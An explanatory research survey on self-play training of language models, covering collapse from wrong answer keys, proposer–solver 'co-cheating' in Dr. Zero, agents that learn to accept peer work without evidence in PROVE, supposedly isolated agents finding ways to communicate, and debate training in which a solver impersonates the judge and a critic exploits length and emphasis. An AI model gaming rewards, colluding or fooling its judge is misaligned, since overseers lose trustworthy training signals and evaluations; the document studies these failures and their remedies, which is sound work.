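The two checks differ by 14 points in the third round, so the exact level is uncertain, but both show a steep fall. One reason is that the questions became harder. The first-round solver got 59 per cent of the first-round questions right but only 47 per cent of the third-round questions. Invalid questions also became more common, and many of them had no correct answer.

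Meanwhile, the solver can become more consistent, as it did in Dineen and colleagues' R-Zero runs, so rising agreement among its answers is a poor guide to accuracy.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answer keys are the main cause of R-Zero's decline. They note that the 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked when 70.6 per cent of its keys were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving with only 48.8 per cent correct. They suggest that training on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

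That comparison uses the keys from each model's best round. The keys from the round in which each model's accuracy first clearly fell are more informative, and the share of correct answers in them varies less between models. It was 50.8 per cent for the smallest model, 52.2 per cent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 42.2 per cent for the largest. There is still no single threshold, but wrong keys remain a plausible major cause of the decline.

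*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Its method starts with some correctly labelled problems, then creates pseudo-labels for a fixed pool of others. The pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as the method moved to harder problems. Voted answer keys therefore don't necessarily get worse when the pool of problems is fixed and some true answers are available at the start.

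Discarding questions on which the solver disagrees with itself does not guarantee correct answer keys. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions about videos and computes the true answers with programs, so majority-vote answers can be checked against them. The majority answer was wrong for 56.8 per cent of question groups with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, all eight attempts agreed on the same wrong answer in 21.3 per cent of groups, so even a filter requiring unanimity would have kept those groups.

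### The Survive or Collapse experiment

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the data gate. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles for up to 700 steps on two tasks. In the coding task, the solver predicts the output of a Python program. The other task uses a toy language with 15 operators and two integer variables, in which an expression such as MAX(x, NEG(y)) always has a single integer value. The toy language removes ambiguous outputs and anything the model might remember about Python.

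Each part of the loop had two settings:

- *Solver's reward.* The grounded version compares each answer with the program's real output. The intrinsic version is the k/16 agreement reward.
- *Proposer's reward.* Both versions equal 1 − pass rate. The grounded version marks the solver against the real output, and the intrinsic version against the output that the proposer stated.
- *Gate.* When on, it admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. When off, it admits anything in a readable format.

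Seven of the eight combinations were tested. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the toy language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Coding accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
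| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The gate made far more difference than the reward on coding. A solver trained only to agree with itself scored within 0.04 of one trained on real outputs when the gate was in place, but every run without the gate ended near zero.

Pu and colleagues tracked the collapse by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. This gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps in both coding runs with an intrinsic solver and no gate. A gap of 1.0 means the solver's answers to each task all agree and are all wrong.

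The gate relies on Python, so these results do not show that a gate based on agreement, like R-Zero's, would work as well. The runs were also shorter than the roughly 1,000 steps after which He and colleagues' most stable runs collapsed, so the gated intrinsic runs might still have failed later.

### The grounded proposer paradox

When the solver had an intrinsic reward and the gate was off, coding runs collapsed sooner with a grounded proposer than with an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox, because giving one role access to the truth seems to speed up the collapse.

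Their explanation is that a grounded proposer concentrates on clear, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers agree most easily. Because the solver is rewarded only for that agreement, its answers reach full agreement sooner, whether or not they are right. The true outputs affect only which tasks the proposer writes, so they never correct the solver's errors.

There is little evidence for this mechanism. With the gate on, a grounded proposer and an intrinsic solver trained entirely on programs with stable outputs and did not collapse, so clear tasks are not harmful in themselves. Elsewhere, Pu and colleagues argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. If so, collapse should be slower with a grounded proposer. In the toy language, the run with the grounded proposer also ended with higher accuracy (0.38) than the run with the intrinsic proposer (0.18). The faster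 collapse on coding was observed in a single comparison and is not yet a general rule.

### How much can the gate leak?

Pu and colleagues then let some rejected coding tasks through and varied the leak rate, which is the probability that a program that fails the gate's test enters the training pool anyway. The share of bad tasks in the pool also depends on how many failing programs the proposer writes. Both the proposer and the solver had intrinsic rewards throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much leakage a grounded solver could tolerate.

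Training signals deteriorated at much lower leak rates than test results did. At a leak rate of 5 per cent, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out output-prediction tasks, the kind being trained, fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 per cent, but it was 0.004 at 40 per cent. A broader average over several kinds of coding test did not reveal this collapse. It was 0.329 at 40 per cent, slightly above its starting value, and fell below that value only at 70 per cent.

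Accuracy also suffered in a run where the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked at 5 per cent. By step 500, it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 with a strict gate throughout and 0.668 with a 5 per cent leak from the start. Unless leaks do more harm later in training, the large difference between the early and late leaks suggests that results vary considerably between runs, and that the thresholds of 5 and 40 per cent are rough.

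### Is a gate always necessary?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The second conclusion does not hold in the toy language. With the gate off, only the solvers with intrinsic rewards collapsed. Those with grounded rewards scored 0.50 and 0.58, close to the untrained model's 0.53. Each score comes from 150 test expressions and has a standard error of about 0.04, so neither result is distinguishable from no change.

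The difference comes from which tasks reach the solver. Without a gate, the Python proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how decimals are displayed or on side effects. A grounded reward then compares the solver's answer with an output that might change on the next run. The toy language cannot express such programs, which Pu and colleagues acknowledge by describing its interpreter as an implicit gate. Both cases fit a narrower conclusion, that a grounded reward can prevent collapse only if a filter or the environment itself ensures that each task has one definite answer.

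Ambiguity may not fully explain why accuracy fell in the grounded runs on coding. A reward that carried no information would probably leave the solver near its starting accuracy of 0.14, but these runs ended below 0.01. One model played both roles, so what it learned as proposer may have made it a worse solver.

A gate also cannot correct a false belief that the solver holds consistently. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) identifies three conditions for a direct correction. The proposer must write a task that exposes the error, the answer key must be right, and the solver must get the task right sometimes but not always. A voted key is wrong whenever the false belief wins the vote. Even a key from running the program doesn't help if the proposer never writes a task that exposes the error. This happened in one experiment, where the researchers planted a false belief in a proposer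 and it did not write the kinds of cases it had been leaving out, even when asked for them.

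## Can proposer and solver collude?

A proposer and a solver can both earn reward from the same wrong answer, and training can make such answers more common. The clearest evidence comes from Dr. Zero, a system for training search agents, in which the share of the solver's answers that matched a wrong answer from the proposer rose from under 0.5 per cent to between 6 and 9 per cent over three rounds. This can happen without either role planning it, and there is no published evidence that a proposer and a solver have deliberately coordinated during training.

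### What counts as collusion

Collusion usually implies intent. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a study of simulated markets, defines it as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, checks whether some of them pursue a hidden objective, based on what they do rather than what they discuss. In self-play, deliberate coordination would mean that the proposer and solver pursue a joint aim, such as keeping the tasks easy, at the expense of the training's purpose. The nearest reported case is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes supposedly isolated agents, neither proposers nor solvers, finding ways to communicate. This was rare but became more frequent over a training run.

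Agents that train together for a shared reward can settle on an arbitrary signal without planning to, simply because it works. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that self-play agents in a cooperative cooking game learned to communicate by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Hu, Lerer and colleagues studied the same problem in the card game Hanabi in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs, exposes such conventions because the new partner does not know them. In a proposer–solver loop, the equivalent might be a turn of phrase that tells the solver which answer the proposer will count as correct. The closest case researchers describe is a model that writes trivial tests for its own code.

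The proposer and solver can also share an error without passing any signal between them. When the proposer states a wrong answer, the solver sometimes makes the same mistake, and training rewards the match. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) call the growth of this kind of agreement co-cheating and stress that it does not imply intentional coordination. They measured it directly in Dr. Zero.

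### Why the zero-sum guarantee lapses

In a two-player zero-sum game, no arrangement can benefit both players. By the minimax theorem, each player has a strategy that secures at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that optimal strategies in such games are interchangeable, so arbitrary habits learned in self-play do no harm against an optimal opponent. In cooperative games, these habits can do harm. For example, robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right when they meet would crash half the time with a robot from another training run.

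Proposer–solver training usually falls between these cases. In the setup that Pu and colleagues analyse, the proposer and solver have different objectives, linked only by the pool of tasks and by the effect of the solver's results on the proposer's reward. The two rewards need not sum to a constant. When they don't, both can rise together and the minimax theorem does not apply.

The proposer's reward function determines whether a shared error can increase the rewards of both roles. Suppose the answer key to a question is wrong and the solver makes five attempts. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The table compares the solver's average reward with three possible rewards for the proposer.

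| Answers matching the wrong key | Solver's average reward | Proposer paid for failure | Proposer paid for partial success | Proposer paid for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the proposer is rewarded for the solver's failures, the two rewards always add up to 1. An answer that matches the key raises the solver's reward and lowers the proposer's by the same amount, so agreeing on an error cannot benefit both. Kuba and colleagues set up their instruction-following system as a minimax game of this kind, but they later added a quality score to both roles' rewards. This gave the roles a common interest, because both gain when the scoring model overrates a reply. Even a strictly zero-sum reward does not ensure correct answers, because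 if the answer key is wrong, the solver's best strategy is to give the wrong answer.

Rewards for partial success are common in systems that check answers with a program, according to *CompassPlay*. Under Dr. Zero's formula, shown in the table, the first match raises the proposer's reward from 0 to 1 and the solver's from 0 to 0.2. After that, their interests conflict. Both therefore benefit if the solver occasionally repeats the proposer's mistake, but only the solver benefits if it does so more often. Their interests align over a wider range under R-Zero's reward, because the proposer's reward keeps rising until half of the answers agree.

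When the proposer earns reward for agreement, every additional match increases the reward for both roles, and a unanimous wrong answer earns as much as a unanimous right one. The same problem occurs when a solver is trained using its own majority vote as the correct answer, but here the proposer's reward also reinforces the problem.

Collusion does not require an agreement between the proposer and solver, because each update follows one role's own reward. Training makes the solver match whatever answer key it receives more often. It also makes the proposer favour questions that produce a number of matches that gives the proposer a high reward.

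The reward for partial success may also be less necessary than it looks. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to insert bugs into real software and to repair them. For a valid bug, the proposer received −0.8 if the solver always or never repaired it, and 1 − 1.8 × pass rate otherwise. One successful repair in five attempts would raise the reward from −0.8 to 0.64. But a version that rewarded the proposer only for valid bugs, regardless of the solver's results, performed almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single pass rate is too noisy for the proposer to learn much from. Their system runs tests to check both the bugs and the repairs, so the result may not carry over to loops without such a check.

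### Tests that any program can pass

Suppose one model writes both a program and its tests, and both roles are rewarded for agreement, measured by the share of tests the program passes. Almost any program will pass a test that checks only whether the program returns something, so with such tests both roles can earn full reward even if the program is wrong.

*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) calls this permissiveness collapse and addresses it by rewarding a test for how much its results reveal about which programs are correct, using a measure of correctness based on known answers. A test that every program passes gets no reward because it provides no such information. Tests that correct programs tend to fail also get no reward.

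Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call this risk "self-collusion" and argue that it is greatest when the model can see the program while writing the tests. They use two separate models with opposing rewards, so the tester gets a higher reward when the program fails. On its own, this would reward tests that expect the wrong output, so Code-A1 runs each test on a correct reference solution and replaces any wrong expected output with the solution's output.

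Wang and colleagues say that separating the models eliminates self-collusion, but their main comparison does not measure how often it occurs. The single-model version there had no access to the program when it wrote tests, a restriction they imposed to prevent self-collusion. The reference solution also helps prevent it, and self-play without outside answers has no reference solution.

### What shared weights add

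When one model plays both roles, the proposer and solver start with the same misconceptions. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) therefore concludes that there is no inherent reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's. Two separate models trained from the same base also start with the same misconceptions. Sharing weights during training adds another problem, because an update that teaches the solver a wrong answer can also make the proposer more likely to put that answer in its next answer key. This may have contributed to the less accurate answer keys in the single-model version of R-Zero.

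Wang and colleagues also propose that a single model that writes both code and tests can offset the penalty for weak tests with the reward for code that passes them. Whether it does depends on how training assigns credit. If a test's tokens receive only the tester's reward, the code's success does not directly reinforce a weak test, but training in one role can still affect the other because they share weights.

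An error shared by the proposer and solver can survive even when Python computes the answer key. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read "at most n" as "less than n". During self-play, the model wrote a one-sentence specification and a program to implement it. The program's output became the answer key, and the same model then answered from the specification alone. In the first round of one run, the researchers could check 431 tasks of this kind. Python ran the programs correctly, but the programs contained the misreading, so every key did too. After three rounds, the model gave the correct answer at most 3 per cent of the time on test questions where the two readings differ.

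That figure rose to between 23 and 58 per cent in four runs when a model without the planted error wrote the program that supplied the answer key. The first method was almost certain to fail, because the researchers had planted the error in the model's programs as well as its answers. The improvement is also a best case, because they knew that the other model did not share the error, which no one would know in real self-play. Still, the comparison shows that running code removes a shared error only if the error is not already in the code.

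### How Dr. Zero trains a search agent

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani et al., 2026) extends the proposer–solver loop to questions that require searching Wikipedia. The proposer receives a source document, can search for more, and writes a question with an answer. The solver sees only the question, searches for evidence, and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the proposer's. The pseudo-label is the proposer's own answer, whereas R-Zero uses a majority vote.

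The two roles are separate models that start from the same base. The solver attempts each question five times, and if k of the answers match the pseudo-label, the proposer earns

proposer's reward = (5 − k) ÷ 4, if 0 < k < 5

proposer's reward = 0, if k is 0 or 5

The proposer also receives a smaller reward for correct formatting. Training compares each question's reward with the rewards of other questions that need the same number of search steps. This saves computation because the proposer does not have to write several questions from one prompt.

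After three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6 per cent on seven question-answering benchmarks, about the same as Search-R1, which was trained on questions and answers from people. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 37.2 per cent after two rounds but fell to 36.0 after the third. Yue and colleagues report that training failures, most often caused by inconsistent token records between search steps, were more frequent in the larger model. The fall therefore may not have come from errors shared by the proposer and solver.

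The search engine provides outside evidence, but nothing outside the models confirms the answer. The proposer is prompted to support each step and the final answer with retrieved passages. Questions that the solver never answers earn no difficulty reward. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that these measures reduce but do not eliminate wrong and ambiguous answers.

### The *False Frontiers* audit

Chen and colleagues reran Dr. Zero for three rounds with two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They saved the source document, the pseudo-label and the solver's five answers at each of 129 training steps. After training, GPT-6 Astra built a reference answer from the source and judged the saved answers against it, leaving about 14 per cent of the cases unresolved.

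The audit's main measure is false agreement, the share of label–answer pairs in which both give the same wrong answer. A wrong label can also make a correct answer look wrong, which Chen and colleagues call lost credit. The two are related by

share of answers that match the label = share of answers that are correct + false agreement − lost credit

The training signal therefore overstates the solver's accuracy whenever false agreement exceeds lost credit.

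In the first round, false agreement averaged 0.4 per cent for the smaller model and 0.3 per cent for the larger. By the third round, it had risen to 6.1 and 8.8 per cent, respectively. In that round, the larger model's answers matched the label 75.2 per cent of the time but were correct only 68.9 per cent of the time. The labels were wrong for 26.3 per cent of the pairs, and the solver repeated about a third of these wrong labels.

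Lost credit fell as false agreement rose. One would expect noisier labels or harder questions alone to increase both disagreement and lost credit.

The solver improved slightly during the co-cheating rather than collapsing. Over the three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's benchmark average rose from 38.4 to 40.0 per cent, and the larger model's rose from 40.9 to 42.8. The co-cheating would therefore not have been detectable from benchmark scores alone.

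### How a wrong answer becomes profitable

When a question has a wrong label, Dr. Zero's formula gives the proposer a reward of 0 if none of the solver's five answers matches the label. If exactly one matches, the reward is (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1, the maximum.

The expected reward makes the incentive clearer. Let q be the probability that any one answer matches the label. With five independent attempts,

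expected reward = 5/4 × [(1 − q) − (1 − q)^5]

The proposer's expected reward is about 0.05 when q is 1 per cent and about 0.39 when q is 10 per cent. It peaks at 0.67 when q is about a third, then falls to 0.25 at 80 per cent. The formula does not depend on whether the label is true, so the proposer's expected reward for an error can grow more than tenfold as the solver begins to repeat it.

The solver's training produces that increase. When one of five answers matches a wrong label, GRPO's formula gives it an advantage of +2 and the other four −0.5 each, even if those four are correct. If no answer matches, the question doesn't push the solver toward the error. The first match may happen by chance, or because the solver learned the error from another question about the same document. It is more likely when the proposer and solver share a base model, because the solver may already be prone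 to the proposer's mistakes.

If all five answers eventually repeat the error, the proposer's reward returns to zero and the solver gets no gradient to correct it. The reward then favors proposing a different question, while the solver still gives the wrong answer to the original one.

### Checking the label and changing the scorer

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies. The more obvious one, multi-sample verification, checks each pseudo-label before training. The same model answers the question three times with the source document and three times without it. If at least two answers agree in each set and both sets have the same majority answer, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the procedure discards the question.

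The second method, CrossFit, changes which solver scores the proposer's questions. It divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Questions from group A go to the solver trained only on group B, and vice versa. The match rate sets the proposer's reward by the same formula as before, and the main solver still trains on all the questions.

The table gives third-round averages, with the 4-billion-parameter model first and the 9-billion-parameter model second.

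| Method | Labels correct | False agreement | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 74.7% / 73.7% | 6.1% / 8.8% | 40.0% / 42.8% |
| Multi-sample verification | 74.7% / 77.0% | 5.7% / 7.2% | 40.7% / 43.6% |
| CrossFit | 81.9% / 85.1% | 3.0% / 3.7% | 48.8% / 51.2% |
| Both | 84.3% / 87.8% | 2.0% / 1.7% | 49.1% / 51.5% |

Repeated checking helped little, raising the benchmark average by less than a point. With 1,325 test questions, the sampling error of a single score is about 1.4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Six answers from one model can all contain the same error, which limits what the check can catch. The check also didn't change the scoring, so a wrong label that passed could still train the solver that would later score questions from the same document.

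CrossFit more than halved false agreement and raised the benchmark averages by 8.8 and 8.4 points. Labels also became more accurate, as expected from the proposer's incentive. A solver that has never trained on a document is less likely to repeat a false answer about it, so the proposer is less often rewarded for a wrong label.

Training the smaller model with CrossFit took 650 GPU-hours, compared with 379 for Dr. Zero and 719 for repeated checking. Halving the training of CrossFit's extra solvers would reduce its total to 515 GPU-hours. In a separate test on saved questions, this change altered false agreement by only 0.1 percentage points.

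### Why a second scorer is not enough

CrossFit may succeed because it scores questions with a different model. Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,000 saved questions. They kept the questions and labels fixed and changed only the training data of the solver that scored the questions.

| Solver that scored the questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 5.8% | 7.3% |
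| Separate solver trained on the same sources | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate solver trained on all the data | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Separate solvers, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solvers, questions split by source document | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate solver trained on the same pseudo-labels learns the same false answers and repeats them when it scores a question. Splitting the questions at random helps only a little, because one document can produce several questions with the same error. If this solver trains on some of them, it can repeat the error when it scores the rest. Splitting by document prevents this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns more generally that models and their evaluators can settle on shared shortcuts if they adapt too closely to each other without outside grounding.

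False agreement fell much further on the saved questions than in full training, where 3.0 and 3.7 per cent remained. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of solvers still share a base model and may read overlapping web pages or related documents. The proposer also continues to adapt during full training. Splitting the sources blocks one way that errors can be rewarded, but it cannot make the remaining agreement trustworthy.

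The benchmark gains are also large compared with the fall in false agreement, so CrossFit may help in other ways. Each extra solver trains on only half the documents and may favour questions of a different difficulty than the main solver would. The test on saved questions isolates CrossFit's effect on false agreement, but not its effect on benchmark scores.

### Could the auditor be wrong?

The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, is itself a language model and could make mistakes that look like co-cheating. If it wrongly rejects a correct answer that the proposer and solver agree on, the audit counts this as false agreement. Harder questions could make such mistakes more common in later rounds.

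The saved questions provide evidence against this explanation. If the auditor had been rejecting many correct labels, a solver trained on other documents should still have matched many of them, and false agreement would have stayed high. Instead, it fell almost to zero. The benchmark gains do not depend on the auditor, because those tests use existing answer keys. The exact level of false agreement is less certain than the difference between methods, especially since the auditor could not resolve one case in seven.

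### Agents that stop checking each other

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studied a related drift in agents that review each other's work. In each of ten episodes, two agents complete separate tasks and then accept or reject each other's results. An agent is allowed to accept only after reading the other's complete work log, but in the main setting the messages are too short to carry the log, so each agent should always reject.

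After each verdict, however, the agents learn whether the work was actually correct. It usually is, so an agent that follows the rule usually learns that its verdict was wrong. The agents keep this feedback in memory and begin to accept work without evidence. With Qwen3.6-27B, neither agent did so in the first episode, but over all ten episodes both accepted without the log 65.0 per cent of the time. If the other agent is right with probability p, blind acceptance earns more than rejection whenever p is above one half. The incentive to accept blindly therefore grows as the agents become more competent.

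This is closer to a learned convention than to a shared error, because most of the work the agents accept is correct. It develops through memory during the interaction, without changing the models' weights, and neither agent sets tasks for the other. As with co-cheating, the reward depends on the verdict, not the evidence for it. Luo and colleagues note that this requires no intent to deceive.

The remedy was to train the agents with a different reward. An agent receives −1 for accepting without the log, even if the work is correct, 0 for rejecting without it, and 1 for a correct verdict based on the full log. This lowered the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without evidence from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent, with no detectable loss of accuracy on their own tasks. When its partner had not received this training, the trained agent still accepted without the log in only 8.5 per cent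 of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent when neither agent had received it.

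## What goes wrong when models are trained to debate before a judge?

Debate rewards a model for exposing another model's mistakes, but also for anything else that persuades the judge. When Google DeepMind tried this in August 2026, adding a critic kept a model's accuracy from falling, but only when there was a limit on how much the critic could write.

### The hope behind debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements before a judge picks a winner. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer.

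The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice gives a wrong count of the prime numbers below one million. She must also give a count for each half of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

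If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy rather than a prediction, because real debaters don't play perfectly and judges make mistakes.

They also compare debate with self-play in Go, where the rules take the place of the judge. Even a novice can see who won a game between two experts by counting the score. But a person or language model judging a debate can accept a false statement, whereas no argument can change the score in Go.

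Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it classified 59.4 per cent of the images correctly. In the debates, an honest player argued for the true digit and a liar for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images, even though the liar needed only one of the nine false digits to fool the judge.

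Most of the successful lies were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink in them. If a player lied that a 5 was an 8, the honest player could not disprove it by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink. The players found this gap in the rules by searching through possible moves, without any training.

### What the players are rewarded for

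Suppose a judge accepts a correct solution 80 per cent of the time after a fair critique, but only 50 per cent of the time after a long, emphatic one. Switching to the emphatic critique raises the critic's average reward from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the solution is still correct.

Opposing rewards remove the debaters' shared incentive to cheat together, but they don't ensure that the judge's verdict is correct. Debaters trained to win will learn to find a decisive counterexample if there is one, but they will also learn to use a tone that the judge trusts too much.

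Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a debater could win by opening with a popular falsehood. Irving and colleagues also anticipated that training might be unstable and cycle, because agents that have learned to be honest could forget how to answer dishonest arguments and then lose when those arguments reappear.

An early experiment gave some support to the hope that training models to debate would help judges reach the right answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on past verdicts, could see only the passages of the story that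 the debaters quoted. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, a setup called consultancy, and the judge's accuracy showed no upward trend. The trained debater quoted 96 per cent more of the story than before training, while the consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself. The correlation between win rates with the training judge and with a different judge was 0.98 for the debaters but 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned the weaknesses of one particular judge.

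Letting the debaters rebut each other seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent after reading one-sided arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's text. Most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers. The judge could not see the story, so the experiment also does not show whether debate helps a judge who can see everything but finds it hard to follow.

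### A model trained on its own verdicts

A model trained without an opponent can learn to persuade a judge while its accuracy stays the same. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so there were many wrong answers it could accept.

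After two rounds, the model as judge accepted 93.8 per cent of the answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 71.6 per cent. The share of correct answers was 20.2 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent at the start. The gap between the two measures has a simple form:

acceptance − accuracy = (share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of answers that are right × share of right answers rejected)

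Before training, 79.1 per cent of the model's answers were wrong. The judge accepted 65.1 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6 per cent of the right ones, so the share of answers it accepted exceeded the share that were right by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 51 percentage points. This gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason at length, about 84 per cent of its answers were correct before training, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points.

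In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not widen, so the reward, not the training method, caused the inflation. The result also depends partly on chance, since acceptance rose in three of five runs with a Gemma model in both roles.

The wrong answers fooled other judges too. In the run with the weakest effect, three judges from different model families all accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 44 per cent before training. When Zhou used the agreement of all three as the reward, they accepted 73 per cent after training.

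Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before assessing the one it was shown worked much better than adding judges. The judge then accepted only 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9 per cent when a prompt told it to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems when it was free to reason, far more than the restricted model it was judging. On programming problems, the same procedure made a weaker judge less reliable, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The procedure therefore works least well on questions the judge cannot answer, where debate is most needed.

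### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a stronger model against a weaker judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's verdict supplies the reward. The model in training was of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both faced competition-style mathematics problems. A round had five steps:

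1. The solver reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem and both texts, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver earns r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
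5. Training updates the single model that plays both roles. The judge never changes.

Papers on debate often call the solver the proposer or generator, although it sets no tasks. The baseline had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. A third version replaced the judge with the true answers to show how well the model could do with perfect marking. In the other runs, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure progress. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the validation problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

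| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays close to its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline's peak and the peak with true answers. That is only 2.1 points, measured across four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had a higher peak than the baseline. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

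The difference after the peak matters more, because someone training a model on questions without known answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall. The baseline's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. Its solver had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to impersonate the other roles, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

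Judge-hacking also generalised more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, while the baseline's ability to win the judge's approval declined less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

### The critic finds exploits too

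In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer text and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed, in a summary also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of exploitation is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

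The critic was still dishonest under the word limits. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. This was because it was rewarded only for votes against the solver. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. With a 150-word limit, it began to use bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy did not fall.

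Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic may not matter much, because only the solver's first answer is used after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. But a tight word limit, meant to remedy one weakness of the judge, can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error, which the judge may then miss.

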